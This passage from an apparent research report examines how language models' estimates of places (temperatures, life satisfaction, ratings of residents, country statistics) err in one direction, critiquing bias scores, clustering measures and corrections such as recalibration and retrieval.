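| 1,500 to 2,000 | 3.9% | +3.76 | +0.89 | +3.08 | +4.07 |
| 2,000 to 2,500 | 2.3% | +7.27 | +3.02 | +5.76 | +8.84 |
| 2,500 to 3,000 | 1.4% | +10.64 | +5.12 | +7.69 | +12.81 |
| 3,000 to 3,500 | 0.6% | +10.92 | +6.95 | +10.42 | +12.34 |
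| 3,500 to 4,000 | 0.5% | +8.58 | +5.41 | +10.97 | +9.68 |
| Above 4,000 | 1.5% | +9.47 | +5.68 | +12.78 | +9.18 |

All four models were far too warm in high mountains. GPT-OSS 120B still had a worldwide bias of −0.57 °C, because it was too cold in the lowlands, where most of the points are. For GPT-5, weighting the nine biases by their share of points gives +0.90 °C, close to the published figure, and about 80 percent of that comes from the 10 percent of points above 1,500 metres. In Kuznetsov and colleagues' figures, only the smaller mini and nano versions of GPT-5 were too cold, although they write that all versions were.

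The three-part identity for squared error also holds with altitude bands in place of regions. For GPT-5, worldwide bias accounts for about 7 percent of the mean squared error, differences between bands for about 43 percent, and variation within bands for the remaining half.

One possible cause of the overestimated mountain temperatures is that the prompt gave the nearest city, which may lie in a warmer valley. But leaving out the place names raised Gemma 27B's worldwide bias from +1.34 to +2.17 °C. Across models, removing the names raised the RMSE by 27 percent on average. No model's bias changed sign, but the size of the bias was less stable, falling in one case from +1.23 to +0.02 °C.

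In the study, the models also estimated how much July temperatures had risen between 1950–1974 and 2000–2024. GPT-5's estimates averaged 0.96 °C, close to the 1.05 °C in ERA5, but were almost uncorrelated with where the warming had occurred. Mistral Small 3.1 answered about 0.8 °C nearly everywhere, so it must have underestimated larger increases and overestimated smaller ones.

These results cover land regardless of how many people live there. The grid includes nearly empty places such as Greenland, and its points lie closer together towards the poles, so an average that counts each point once gives high latitudes extra weight. The bias of +9 °C above 4,000 metres affects few inhabitants and does not show how accurately a model estimates a country's average temperature.

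### Signed errors for whole countries

No study appears to have published signed errors by country or region for models from 2025 or 2026 on income, infant mortality or emissions. The evidence for whole countries comes from surveys and judgements. In the clearest case, the test by Powdthavee and Geiger described earlier, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash overestimated perceived support for climate action almost everywhere, and by more in poorer countries.

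For life satisfaction, the direction of the models' error varied by country. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) gave four models the characteristics and country of 64,000 survey respondents in 64 countries, and asked the models to predict each person's life satisfaction. The researchers estimated how far each country differed from the United States after adjusting for income, health, education and employment. The real differences ranged from −2.1 to +1.0 points, but those in the models' predictions were mostly between −0.5 and +0.5.

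Mexico, Colombia and Peru had significantly higher life satisfaction than their circumstances would predict, but the models put their adjusted scores near zero or below. Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe had the lowest adjusted scores, but the models put them only slightly below average. Relative to the United States, the models therefore underestimated adjusted life satisfaction in the three Latin American countries and overestimated it in the other three. These results concern adjusted differences, not errors in national averages, and the models were given far more information than a country's name.

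*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* shows how much of the error in each region came from rating a whole society's norms consistently too high or too low, but not which of the two occurred. GPT-5.4 had nearly the same mean absolute error for the West, Latin America, Asia and Africa, between 0.91 and 0.94 scale points. Subtracting each society's signed bias reduced the error to 0.66 for the West and 0.81 for Africa, so this bias accounted for more of the error for the West. For Claude Opus 4.6, the subtraction left the error for Africa unchanged at 0.78.

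Some published "overvaluations" are measured against a trend in the model's own answers rather than a true value. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* fits a line between GDP per person and the compensation that a model sets for an hour's delay, then counts the countries above the line. Averaged over five models, the share of countries above the line was 24 percent in South America, 28 percent in Asia, 41 percent in North America, 52 percent in Europe, 53 percent in Africa and 65 percent in Oceania. A model that set compensation far too low everywhere would therefore still have countries above the line. The shares also depend on the wording of the prompt. With one version, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave most countries the maximum of $25, which put 98 percent of African countries above the line.

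The quickest way to get signed errors for ordinary national statistics may be to reuse existing model answers. For example, Afolabi and colleagues published the individual outputs they marked right or wrong, so anyone could calculate the signed errors.

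## Bias scores when there is no true value

Signed error requires a reference value, so it is undefined for topics such as the "average morality of residents". If a model rates morality at 4.0 in one town and 7.0 in another (invented figures), nobody can say whether either rating is too high or too low. Researchers therefore look for patterns in the ratings across places.

Manvi and colleagues had the five models from 2023 rate residents' likability, attractiveness, morality, intelligence and work ethic, using the same prompts and places as for the measurable topics. In their view, an unbiased model would give every place the same rating, give random ratings or refuse to answer. This standard is partly a moral judgement, because it treats any generalisation about a place's residents as bias. Someone who thinks hours worked measure work ethic, for example, could object that work ethic ratings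 should differ between places.

As a control, the models also rated topics that barely depend on geography, such as body temperature and the nitrogen content of the air. Their ratings showed little agreement on where these were high or low. On the five sensitive topics, ratings were consistently low across models for much of Africa and parts of the Middle East and South Asia, and consistently high for North America, Europe, Australia and parts of East Asia.

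### Correlation, spread and answer rate

Manvi and colleagues combine three quantities into a bias score:

bias score = correlation × spread × (answer rate)²

The correlation is the Spearman correlation between the ratings and an anchor, a measured quantity that represents the suspected bias. Their anchor is infant survival, a proxy for living conditions. The spread is the ratings' mean absolute deviation, their average distance from their own mean rather than from true values. On a scale from 0.0 to 9.9, the spread cannot exceed 4.95. The answer rate is the share of prompts that produce a rating.

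Each factor is at or near zero for one kind of acceptable behaviour. Random ratings have almost no correlation with the anchor, identical ratings have no spread, and a model that always refuses has an answer rate of zero.

Random ratings would be unrelated to every characteristic of a place, but nobody can test every characteristic. Infant survival predicted the ratings better than population density, built-up area or night lights did. A low score rules out bias only along the characteristic chosen as the anchor, so a model that preferred coastal towns to inland towns with the same infant survival could still score zero.

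The score includes the spread because large differences between ratings seem less appropriate on a sensitive topic. Manvi and colleagues consider ratings of 5.3, 5.9 and 6.7 more appropriate than 3.3, 6.7 and 9.5, although the order is the same.

The bias score uses the square of the answer rate to reward refusals more. Mixtral answered only 67 percent of the prompts about intelligence, so its score was 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.67² = 0.19. Without the square, the score would have been 0.28. If Mixtral had answered every prompt with the same pattern of ratings, the score would have been 0.42. How much to reward refusals is a choice, and the formula ignores which places a model refuses to rate.

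The table shows the results for morality.

| Model | Correlation with infant survival | Spread | Answer rate | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 0.63 | 1.23 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.45 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.17 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Gemini Pro answered every prompt, so dividing its bias score by its correlation gives 0.77 / 0.63 = 1.22, which matches the spread of its ratings apart from rounding. Its score is far above GPT-3.5 Turbo's mainly because its ratings were five times as spread out; the two models' correlations differ much less.

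### How a near-zero score can hide a ranking

GPT-4 Turbo's bias score on morality is low even when its ratings correlate with infant survival. Its score is 0.01, with a correlation of 0.10. When Manvi and colleagues used the expected value of the rating, calculated from the token probabilities, the correlation rose to 0.55. The spread was still 0.12, so the score would be only about 0.06. That is less than a tenth of Gemini Pro's score, even though the two models' rankings follow infant survival almost equally closely.

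In an invented example, a model rates the richer half of places 5.0 and the poorer half 4.9, so the spread is 0.05. If infant survival is higher in every place in the richer half, its correlation with the ratings is about 0.87, and the bias score is 0.04. A person reading single ratings would hardly notice the difference, but software that shortlists the top half would exclude every place in the poorer half.

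A model with a small bias score can still make one-sided choices. On the ChatGPT website, Manvi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether to visit Africa or Europe for various purposes. It chose Europe all 50 times for meeting likable, attractive, moral, intelligent or hard-working people, and Africa all 30 times for safaris, wildlife and deserts. Yet GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias score was only 0.11 for both likability and morality. When asked open-ended questions, such as which countries have kind neighbours, GPT-3.5 named countries with a median of 3.15 infant deaths per 1,000 births, compared with 14 for the countries it left out.

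### The sign depends on the anchor

A positive bias score with infant survival as the anchor means the model tends to rate places higher where more infants survive. Unlike a positive signed error, this score doesn't show that any rating is too high. Adding two points to every rating would leave the score unchanged, as long as the ratings stayed within the scale.

Replacing infant survival with infant mortality reverses the anchor's order, so the score changes sign but not size, and Gemini Pro's +0.77 becomes −0.77 for the same ratings. Wongso and colleagues use infant mortality in GeoDecisions, so their negative scores indicate the same kind of bias as the positive ones in the 2024 paper. The sign also depends on how the topic is worded, because a model that rates poor places low on honesty would presumably rate them high on dishonesty.

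### Results from 2024 and 2026

The table compares the 2024 scores with those of the six decision models in GeoDecisions, all given the full prompt. The 2026 signs are reversed here so that a positive number always means higher ratings in places with better living conditions. The averages for the decision models are calculated from the five topics.

| Model | Morality | Intelligence | Attractiveness | Work ethic | Likability | Average |
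|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2024 paper** | | | | | | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| **GeoDecisions, 2026** | | | | | | |
| pplx-decider-v1.2 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
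| GLiDE-27B | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| KnowLine-31B-Gen1 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Sieve-31B-v3 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Jev-1.14 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.28 |

The scores do not show a general improvement. On intelligence, three of the newer models have higher bias scores than Gemini Pro, the most biased of the older ones. The comparison is imperfect because the 2024 scores use written ratings and the 2026 scores use expected values. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, switching to expected values would raise the intelligence score from 0.33 to about 0.39, still below the score of every newer model except GPT-6 Luna.

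Wongso and colleagues attribute most of the bias in the open decision models to the language models they are based on. Further training may have added some. Gemma-4-31B-it was nearly unbiased on attractiveness, scoring −0.01 in the table's convention, but the two decision models based on it both scored 0.33.

GPT-6 Luna appears to be the exception because it rates almost every place about 5.0, which gives it low bias scores on intelligence, morality and attractiveness. In a smaller test on 500 places, identified by address, its intelligence ratings had a correlation of −0.62 with infant mortality, a spread of 0.10 and an answer rate of 0.88. The figures for Jev-1.14 were −0.90, 0.70 and 1.00. The two models' implied bias scores differ by a factor of 13, although their correlations differ by a factor of about 1.5.

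The same test shows how much the score can depend on wording. When the prompt asked how smart the residents were instead of asking for their average intelligence, Jev-1.14's correlation barely changed, from −0.90 to −0.83, but its spread fell from 0.70 to 0.41. The size of its score therefore fell from 0.63 to 0.34, although the model still ranked places in much the same way. Reporting the three factors separately would show which of them had changed.

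### Other subjective questions

Asking a model to choose between two places measures bias without relying on the spread of its ratings. *The silicon gaze* (Kerche, Zook and Graham, 2026) asked GPT-4o-mini 20.3 million such questions, including which of two countries had smarter people, and found that it favoured Western and affluent places. A forced choice reveals even a weak preference, but it doesn't show how strong the preference is or let the model rate two places as equal.

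The direction of the bias varies by model and topic. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) repeated part of this test with five models and 15 countries. On four subjective traits, such as which country had cooler people or a more interesting culture, Mistral Small 4, Qwen3-30B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked the Global South higher on average. All five models shifted towards the South when the question came up while they were writing a video script, and towards the North when it had no context. These traits differ from intelligence and morality, so the results do not contradict GeoDecisions.

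The same models can favour richer places on one trait and poorer places on another. In *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026), six models rated people from 31 Chinese provincial-level regions. The ratings had an average correlation with GDP of 0.81 for competence and −0.33 for warmth. These opposite patterns would partly cancel out in a score that combined the two traits.

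### Misusing the score on measurable statistics

The bias score assumes that the right answer does not vary with the anchor. In *GeoGR2*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025) nevertheless apply it to infant mortality, GDP, temperature and rainfall, with population density as the anchor, and write that a fair model's predictions should be uncorrelated with density. But if infant mortality is lower in dense cities, accurate predictions must also be lower there.

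In an invented example, four cities have correct infant-mortality ratings of 8, 6, 4 and 2, in order from least to most dense. If a model gives exactly these ratings, they have a correlation of −1 with density and a spread of 2, so the model's bias score is −2. If a model answers 5 for every city, its ratings have no spread and its score is zero. The score therefore makes a perfectly accurate model look more biased than one that doesn't distinguish between the cities.

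Figures from the 2024 paper show the same problem with infant mortality as both topic and anchor. GPT-4 Turbo's ratings had a correlation of 0.83 with the true values, a spread of 1.97 and an answer rate of 1.00, so their score would be 1.64, more than twice Gemini Pro's score for morality. If GPT-4 Turbo had ranked every place correctly with the same spread, the score would have risen to 1.97.

Tang and colleagues use the score to judge a method in which a language model revises its ratings after seeing those of related places. For Gemini 3 Flash on infant mortality, the method raised the correlation with the true values only from 0.870 to 0.879, but moved the bias score from −0.456 to −0.061. They describe this as an 86.6 percent reduction in bias. The reduction could come from a weaker link with population density, a smaller spread of ratings or both, but their tables give only the product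 of the two. They suggest that repeated revision narrows the range of the ratings. Moving every rating halfway towards the mean would halve the score without changing the order of any two places.

To judge fairness on a measurable statistic, researchers should use a model's errors instead of its predictions. A perfect model has no rank errors, however the true values relate to population density. Tang and colleagues mention one error in the predictions in an appendix, where they report that all the models they tested tended to overestimate China's GDP, even after the revisions.

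### Scores for clustered errors

Other scores test whether a model's mistakes cluster geographically. In *GeoBs*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compare several of these scores for models that classify images or predict local statistics. They mark each answer as right or wrong and compare the pattern of right and wrong answers across locations with one that has no geographic structure.

One score, called spatial self-information, measures how improbable the observed clustering would be if the same marks were rearranged at random. It is closely related to Moran's I, a standard measure of how similar neighbouring places are. Other scores divide a neighbourhood into squares, rings or sectors and compare the share of right answers in each patch with the share in the whole neighbourhood. With p for the neighbourhood's share and q for the patch's, the difference is

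p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln[(1 − p) / (1 − q)]

Suppose a model is right about half the places in a neighbourhood. If it is also right about half the places in every patch, the difference is zero. If it is right about 90 percent of the places in the northern half and 10 percent in the southern half, the difference is 0.51 for each half. The score averages the patches, weighted by their number of places, so it is also 0.51. Swapping north and south would not change the score.

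These scores do not show whether a model's estimates tend to be too high or too low. For numerical predictions, Wang and colleagues count an answer as right if its absolute error is below a threshold, so overestimates and underestimates of the same size score the same. Model 1 in the earlier invented example was 5 points too high throughout one region and 5 points too low throughout the other. Whatever the threshold, its answers would all count as right or all count as wrong, leaving no clusters to detect. Marking estimates as too high or too low instead would reveal the clustering, but the score would still not show which region had the overestimates.

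The overall error rate can also distort a clustering score. Wongso and colleagues point out that a model that is wrong almost everywhere gets a high self-information score, wherever its few correct answers fall. They therefore shuffle the right and wrong marks among the places, calculate the score again and subtract it from the original:

corrected score = score of the real pattern − score of the shuffled pattern

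The correction made a large difference when models had to identify the subject of everyday photos. pplx-decider-v1.2 had a self-information score of 40.2 when given the photo, and 381 when given only the coordinates and asked to predict what a photo taken there would show. The correction reduced these scores to 19.5 and 15.3, so the raw score of 381 came mostly from the number of mistakes. Because Wongso and colleagues used only one random shuffle, the correction includes some chance variation.

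More accurate models can have more clustered errors. On the photos, the four open decision models were right 62.8 to 64.4 percent of the time, compared with 50.1 percent for an older image classifier trained for the task. Their corrected clustering scores were 19.5 to 28.2, compared with 5.9 for the classifier.

### The price of an hour's wait

Even without a true value, comparing a model's answers with an economic indicator can give a direction of bias, but that direction depends on the comparison. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, from October 2026, asked five models whether a user in each of 193 countries should accept money for waiting an hour. The offers ran from $1 to $25 in 49 steps, and the study estimated the amount at which each model switched from no to yes.

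The average answer was lowest for Africa, at $7.50, and highest for Europe, at $12.20. But relative to the fitted line described earlier, which accounts for income using the logarithm of GDP per person, the models overvalued a slightly larger share of countries in Africa than in Europe.

The $25 limit can distort this share. Suppose the fitted line predicts $24 for a poor country and $26 for a rich one (invented figures). If the model answers $25 for both, the poor country counts as overvalued and the rich one as undervalued, even though the model gave them the same value. The limit distorted the share for one of the three wordings, where Claude Haiku 4.5 gave most countries the maximum. With that wording, 98.1 percent of African countries counted as overvalued, compared with an average of about 44 percent for the other two.

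## Why estimates lean one way, and what corrects them

A model's estimates for a region can be consistently too high or too low because the model pulls every figure towards an average, its figures are old, its training text contains little about the region, or the reference values are wrong. Each cause suggests a different correction. Some corrections reduce signed bias, some reduce absolute error, and a few reduce one but increase the other. Few researchers publish signed errors for country statistics, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks such as predicting survey answers or checking facts.

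### Shrinkage towards an average

In an invented example, a model's estimate of the share of people with electricity is always 0.8 times the true value R plus 0.2 times a world mean of 70 percent:

estimate = 0.8 × R + 0.2 × 70

signed error = estimate − R = 0.2 × (70 − R)

A country with a true value of 40 percent gets an estimate of 46, 6 points too high, and one at 95 percent gets 90, 5 points too low. The estimates lie on a straight line, so their correlation with the true values is 1, and no country has a rank error. If the true values average 70, the world signed bias is zero. But each region's signed bias is 0.2 × (70 − the region's true average), so the model overestimates access in poorly supplied regions and underestimates it in well supplied ones. The estimated gap between any two regions is 80 percent of the true gap.

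Shrinkage can be a reasonable response to uncertainty. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud, 2025) explains this for models that predict household wealth from satellite images. If the training data contain thousands of places with a wealth score around 70 and only one with a score of 80, a model that minimises its error will predict a score closer to 70 for the richer place. The paper's predictions for African neighbourhoods were too high for poor places and too low for wealthy ones.

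An example with invented figures shows why this lowers the total error. The true values have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 20, and a model's initial estimates of them are unbiased but noisy, with errors that have a standard deviation of 10. If the model reports these estimates unchanged, the mean squared error is 10² = 100. If it multiplies them by 0.8 and adds 14, the noise contributes 0.64 × 100 = 64 and the shrinkage contributes 0.04 × 400 = 16, for a total of 80. The adjustment makes the model more accurate overall but also introduces a regional bias.

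Developers do not train language models to minimise squared error on country statistics, so this explanation applies to the models only by analogy, but they do show the pattern. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 open-weight models 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, and the typical model switched at about 2 million. Their slopes imply that they overestimated a quantity 100 times smaller than the switching point by a factor of about 3 to 9. The models had 3 to 72 billion parameters and ran with their reasoning modes off, so the largest current systems may show this pattern less strongly.

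Pataranutaporn and colleagues found a similar flattening between countries in their well-being study. Adjusted life satisfaction differed far less between countries in the predictions of the four models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B) than in the survey. Llama's predictions had the narrowest range, only 0.4 points. The models also flattened the effect of income. Satisfaction rises more steeply with income in less developed countries than in developed ones, but all four models predicted nearly the same rise in both.

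Shrinkage alone does not account for these results. It would have kept the countries in order, but the models gave some of the most satisfied Latin American countries adjusted scores below that of the United States. The models' flattening also did not minimise error, since their mean absolute errors were 1.57 to 1.80 points, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary regression.

### Recalibration

To undo shrinkage, researchers can fit a line relating a model's estimates to reference values in countries that have good data, then use it to adjust the estimates for other countries. The two ways to fit the line affect bias and error differently.

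Pettersson and colleagues predict the estimates from the true values, which gives a slope k and an intercept m, and then solve for the true value:

corrected estimate = (estimate − m) / k

In the electricity example, (46 − 14) / 0.8 = 40, so the correction recovers the true value. With noisy estimates, it removes the regional bias on average, but dividing by 0.8 also increases the noise by a quarter. The mean squared error in the calculation above would rise from 80 back to 100. Pettersson and colleagues accept the larger error because they want to measure the effects of aid programmes, and uncorrected predictions would show each effect at only k times its true size.

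Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted the line the other way round, predicting the true values from the estimates. This minimises error but leaves shrinkage in place. It would not change any estimates in the noisy electricity example, because they already have the smallest error a straight-line adjustment can achieve. On the Fermi problems, it removed the models' overall bias, but the error of a single answer fell by a median of only 2.7 percent, and the estimates for small and large quantities remained compressed.

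Averaging repeated answers helps even less. When Fortuna and Bertalanič averaged 30 answers from the same model, the error fell by a median of 1.7 percent, because the model made much the same error each time it answered a question. Averaging across five different models of similar accuracy gave an error 6.6 percent lower than averaging five answers from a single one of those models. But every model in the main experiment had a positive average error, so averaging across models did not reduce the overall bias.

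Researchers can also recalibrate estimates for each group separately. *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (2023) examines wealth maps made from satellite images, which tend to understate the difference between cities and the countryside. The researchers adjusted the average prediction for urban and rural areas separately. This reduced the systematic bias between them but raised the share of variation in wealth that the predictions explained by at most 0.02, so the correction worked almost entirely on signed bias. In Mexico, however, it created a new bias towards rural areas in a simulated aid programme. The correction also required knowing which places were urban, and when the researchers had to predict this from the images, it brought no significant improvement in most countries.

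A correction fitted in one part of the world can make estimates worse in another. Suppose researchers find that a model's answers follow 0.8 × R + 14 in countries with good data, but in a region without data the answers follow 0.8 × R + 4 (invented figures). For a country in that region where the true value R is 40, the model answers 36, an error of −4. The correction turns this into (36 − 14) / 0.8 = 27.5, an error of −12.5. To test for this, researchers should hold out whole regions when they fit the line, as Buckmann and colleagues did with American states, though they can only hold out regions that have reference values.

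Pataranutaporn and colleagues tried to correct the bias by changing the prompt. After adjustment for personal circumstances, Claude 3.5 Haiku had rated life satisfaction in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe at least as high as in the United States, although people in those four countries report much lower satisfaction. The researchers added to the prompt the finding that average life satisfaction is typically lower in Sub-Saharan countries than in most other regions. Claude's adjusted scores for all four countries then fell significantly below the American one, and its absolute error for them fell substantially, though part of the overestimate remained. Its predictions also changed for Latin American and other countries that the added text did not mention, so a correction of this kind needs checking in every region.

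### Outdated figures

A model can recall a figure perfectly and still be wrong because the country has changed since. If an indicator grows at a yearly rate g and the model's figure is L years old, then

estimate / current value = 1 / (1 + g)^L

If an economy grows 7 percent a year and the figure is three years old, the ratio is 1 / 1.225 = 0.82, so the estimate is about 18 percent too low. At 2 percent growth, it is only 6 percent too low. Figures of the same age therefore produce a larger underestimate in a fast-growing region than in a slow-growing one. The sign reverses for a falling indicator, so if infant mortality drops by 4 percent a year, a three-year-old figure is 13 percent too high. Old data make a rapidly improving country look worse off on both indicators.

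*WorldBench* (Moayeri et al.) compared the answers of 20 models from 2023 with World Bank data for different years. Thirteen of the models matched the 2021 data best, which suggests that their knowledge was already somewhat out of date. But the age of the figures explained little of the error. In one extreme case, changing the reference year from 2021 to 2022 raised a model's average error only from 0.50 to 0.54, so most of the error remained even with the better-fitting year. Naming a year in the prompt did not remove the gaps between regions either.

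*WorldBench* averaged each reference value over three years, so the values were slightly out of date. For an indicator growing 7 percent a year, such an average is about 6 percent below the latest figure. A model that gave the latest figure would therefore seem to overestimate by nearly 7 percent, and one that gave the previous year's figure would seem almost exactly right.

### Retrieval and its limits

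The obvious way to correct old figures is retrieval, or searching for documents and adding them to the prompt before the model answers. If the search returns the right figure and the model copies it, both signed bias and absolute error disappear. *WorldBench* included one Cohere model tested with and without internet search. With search, its average error fell from 0.416 to 0.231, and the difference in error between its best and worst income groups fell from 0.15 to 0.02, about what a random grouping of countries would give.

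This is a strong result, but it covers only one model, from 2023, and an average error of 0.231 is still large. Search cannot have removed the regional gap, since every model in *WorldBench* had a gap of at least 0.1 between its best and worst regions. The errors are absolute, so they do not show whether search removed a bias in one direction.

Naming a source in an answer does not prove that the model retrieved the figure from it. In *WorldBench*, 650 of the models' replies mentioned the World Bank, and the average error of those replies was 0.465, no lower than that of the other replies.

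Retrieval works best for prominent statistics. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, the search system found new American statistics within hours of publication, so the researchers think search was not the main cause of errors made before a release. National figures for a small, poor country may be much harder to find, and some do not exist.

Access to a general reference work can lower a model's score. In *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025) asked three models to mark 600 news statements from six regions as true, false or unclear. The models saw each statement alone, with a Wikipedia lookup tool, or with the article it came from. In the table, the gap is the difference in the share of correct answers between the Global North (here Europe, North America and Asia-Pacific) and the Global South. The shares of wrong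 and unclear answers are calculated from the published counts.

| Model and material | Correct | Wrong | Unclear | North–South gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, statement alone | 65.0% | 4.3% | 30.7% | 19.4 |
| GPT-4o, Wikipedia | 32.8% | 1.2% | 66.0% | 19.0 |
| GPT-4o, correct article | 98.7% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, statement alone | 84.8% | 7.0% | 8.2% | 14.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Wikipedia | 48.5% | 4.0% | 47.5% | 29.0 |
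| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correct article | 98.7% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, statement alone | 82.2% | 16.7% | 1.2% | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Wikipedia | 80.2% | 15.8% | 4.0% | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, correct article | 99.0% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 1.4 |

With Wikipedia, GPT-4o and Claude gave far fewer correct answers, and Claude's regional gap doubled. Both answered "unclear" much more often, presumably because Wikipedia seldom covers individual news claims, but they did not give more wrong answers. The share of GPT-4o's definite answers that were right rose slightly, from 94 to 97 percent. In a test of country statistics, a model that declined to answer more often could lower its average error while giving users in poorly documented countries fewer answers. Giving the models the correct article nearly closed the gap in all three, which suggests that the main obstacle was finding the right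 document.

Models find it harder to use retrieved evidence that does not contain the answer. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B whether armed conflict in 22 countries would escalate. Escalation meant that deaths over 30 days exceeded 130 percent of their recent level. Nemkova sorted the countries by the number of English-language news articles per conflict event, which ranged from 0.29 in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel. The models first received only a country and a period, then also the number of conflict events in each of three earlier months.

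Nemkova judges the forecasts by their F1 score, which combines the share of predicted escalations that happened with the share of actual escalations that the model predicted. Adding the event counts lowered this score for the seven least-covered countries and raised it for the four most-covered. Predicted escalations and wrong forecasts can also be counted from the published figures, and are shown here without and with the event counts.

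| Model and countries | Cases | Actual escalations | Predicted escalations | Wrong forecasts | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, least covered | 210 | 53 | 145 → 43 | 134 → 80 | 0.32 → 0.17 |
| Llama, least covered | 210 | 53 | 210 → 70 | 157 → 81 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
| GPT-4o, most covered | 120 | 5 | 0 → 27 | 5 → 26 | 0.00 → 0.19 |
| Llama, most covered | 120 | 5 | 35 → 35 | 36 → 34 | 0.10 → 0.15 |

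Without the event counts, both models predicted far too many escalations in the least-covered countries, and Llama predicted one every time. Adding the counts removed most of this bias and cut wrong forecasts by at least 40 percent. The F1 score still fell, because it does not count correct predictions that a conflict will not escalate. In the most-covered countries, adding the counts raised GPT-4o's F1 score but also led to five times as many wrong forecasts.

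Whether the evidence helped therefore depends on the purpose. For an early-warning system, the counts did harm, since GPT-4o caught 32 of the 53 escalations in the least-covered countries without them and only 8 with them. Neither version was good, because a model that always answered no would have made only 53 wrong forecasts there. Nemkova also shows that a simple regression without country names had a higher overall F1 score than either language model, but the regression had details of recent deaths that the language models lacked.

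*Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) reports similarly disappointing results for GPT-4. Adding retrieved material left its accuracy unchanged for Ethiopia and lowered it by 2 to 13 percentage points for Sudan, Somalia, Israel and Iran. Both studies concern forecasts, for which no document can supply the answer. Their results are reason for caution about using retrieval to estimate missing statistics, but they provide little evidence about using it to look up published ones.

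### Thin coverage

There is only modest quantitative evidence that errors are larger for poor countries because there is less training text about them, though many researchers give this explanation. In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tested how well a regression could recover the coordinates of places from language models' hidden states. For the Pythia models, whose training data are public, they counted how often each country's name appeared in a sample of that data. Errors were smaller for places in frequently named countries, but the correlation was mild, and it was not significant for the smallest model.

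Larger models located places more accurately on every continent, but the relative inequality of their errors between countries, measured by the Gini coefficient, was higher. These are older models, and locating a town is a different skill from knowing a country's income. Other studies use stand-ins for the amount of training text, such as internet use in Powdthavee and Geiger's survey test or news coverage in Nemkova's study. Nemkova notes that such a correlation cannot establish a cause without access to the training data.

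For ordinary country statistics, the link to training data is still a conjecture. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the availability of training data plays a large role, but they note that the World Bank publishes figures for all countries and that the models had probably seen them. If so, a shortage of text would mean that a figure for Chad appears less often than one for France, not that it is missing. To test the link, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different amounts of text about the same country.

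A shortage of text also explains only why errors are large. Their direction depends on what the model uses in place of the missing knowledge. If it uses a world average, its estimates shrink toward that average. It may also borrow from similar or neighbouring countries, which produces a different pattern. Suppose 90 percent of people in one country have electricity and the average among its neighbours is 50 percent (invented figures). A model that gives the two figures equal weight will answer 70 for the country, 20 points too low, and will tend to overestimate its neighbours. These errors largely cancel within the region. But if the model borrows mainly from the region's best-documented country, and that country is also the richest, it will overestimate income in the region as a whole.

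No published experiment appears to have tested this borrowing between countries directly, but Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed that some models generalise between things with similar descriptions. They gave the four models fake research papers that linked, for example, listening to unicorn voices to higher life satisfaction and having a dinosaur companion to lower life satisfaction. They then asked about people with other invented traits whose wording lay between the two. The predictions of GPT-4o mini, Gemma and Llama changed gradually along this scale, and reversing the papers' findings reversed the change, while Claude's predictions barely changed.

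When Powdthavee and Geiger gave models a full description of one real country under the name of another, the average error changed by less than one percentage point. The models evidently relied on the description, not on particular knowledge of the named country. They would then give similar estimates for two countries with similar descriptions, even if people's actual views in those countries differed.

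### Revising estimates with nearby places

Borrowing from neighbours can also serve as a correction, since nearby places often do resemble each other. Tang and colleagues built their method, GeoGR², on this idea. It needs no known values of the indicator and works in four steps:

1. A language model rates each place separately, using the address and map data from the GeoLLM prompt.
2. For each place, the method selects the ten nearest places in the dataset and some others that the model considers comparable.
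3. It looks up related variables that the model has chosen, such as climate data.
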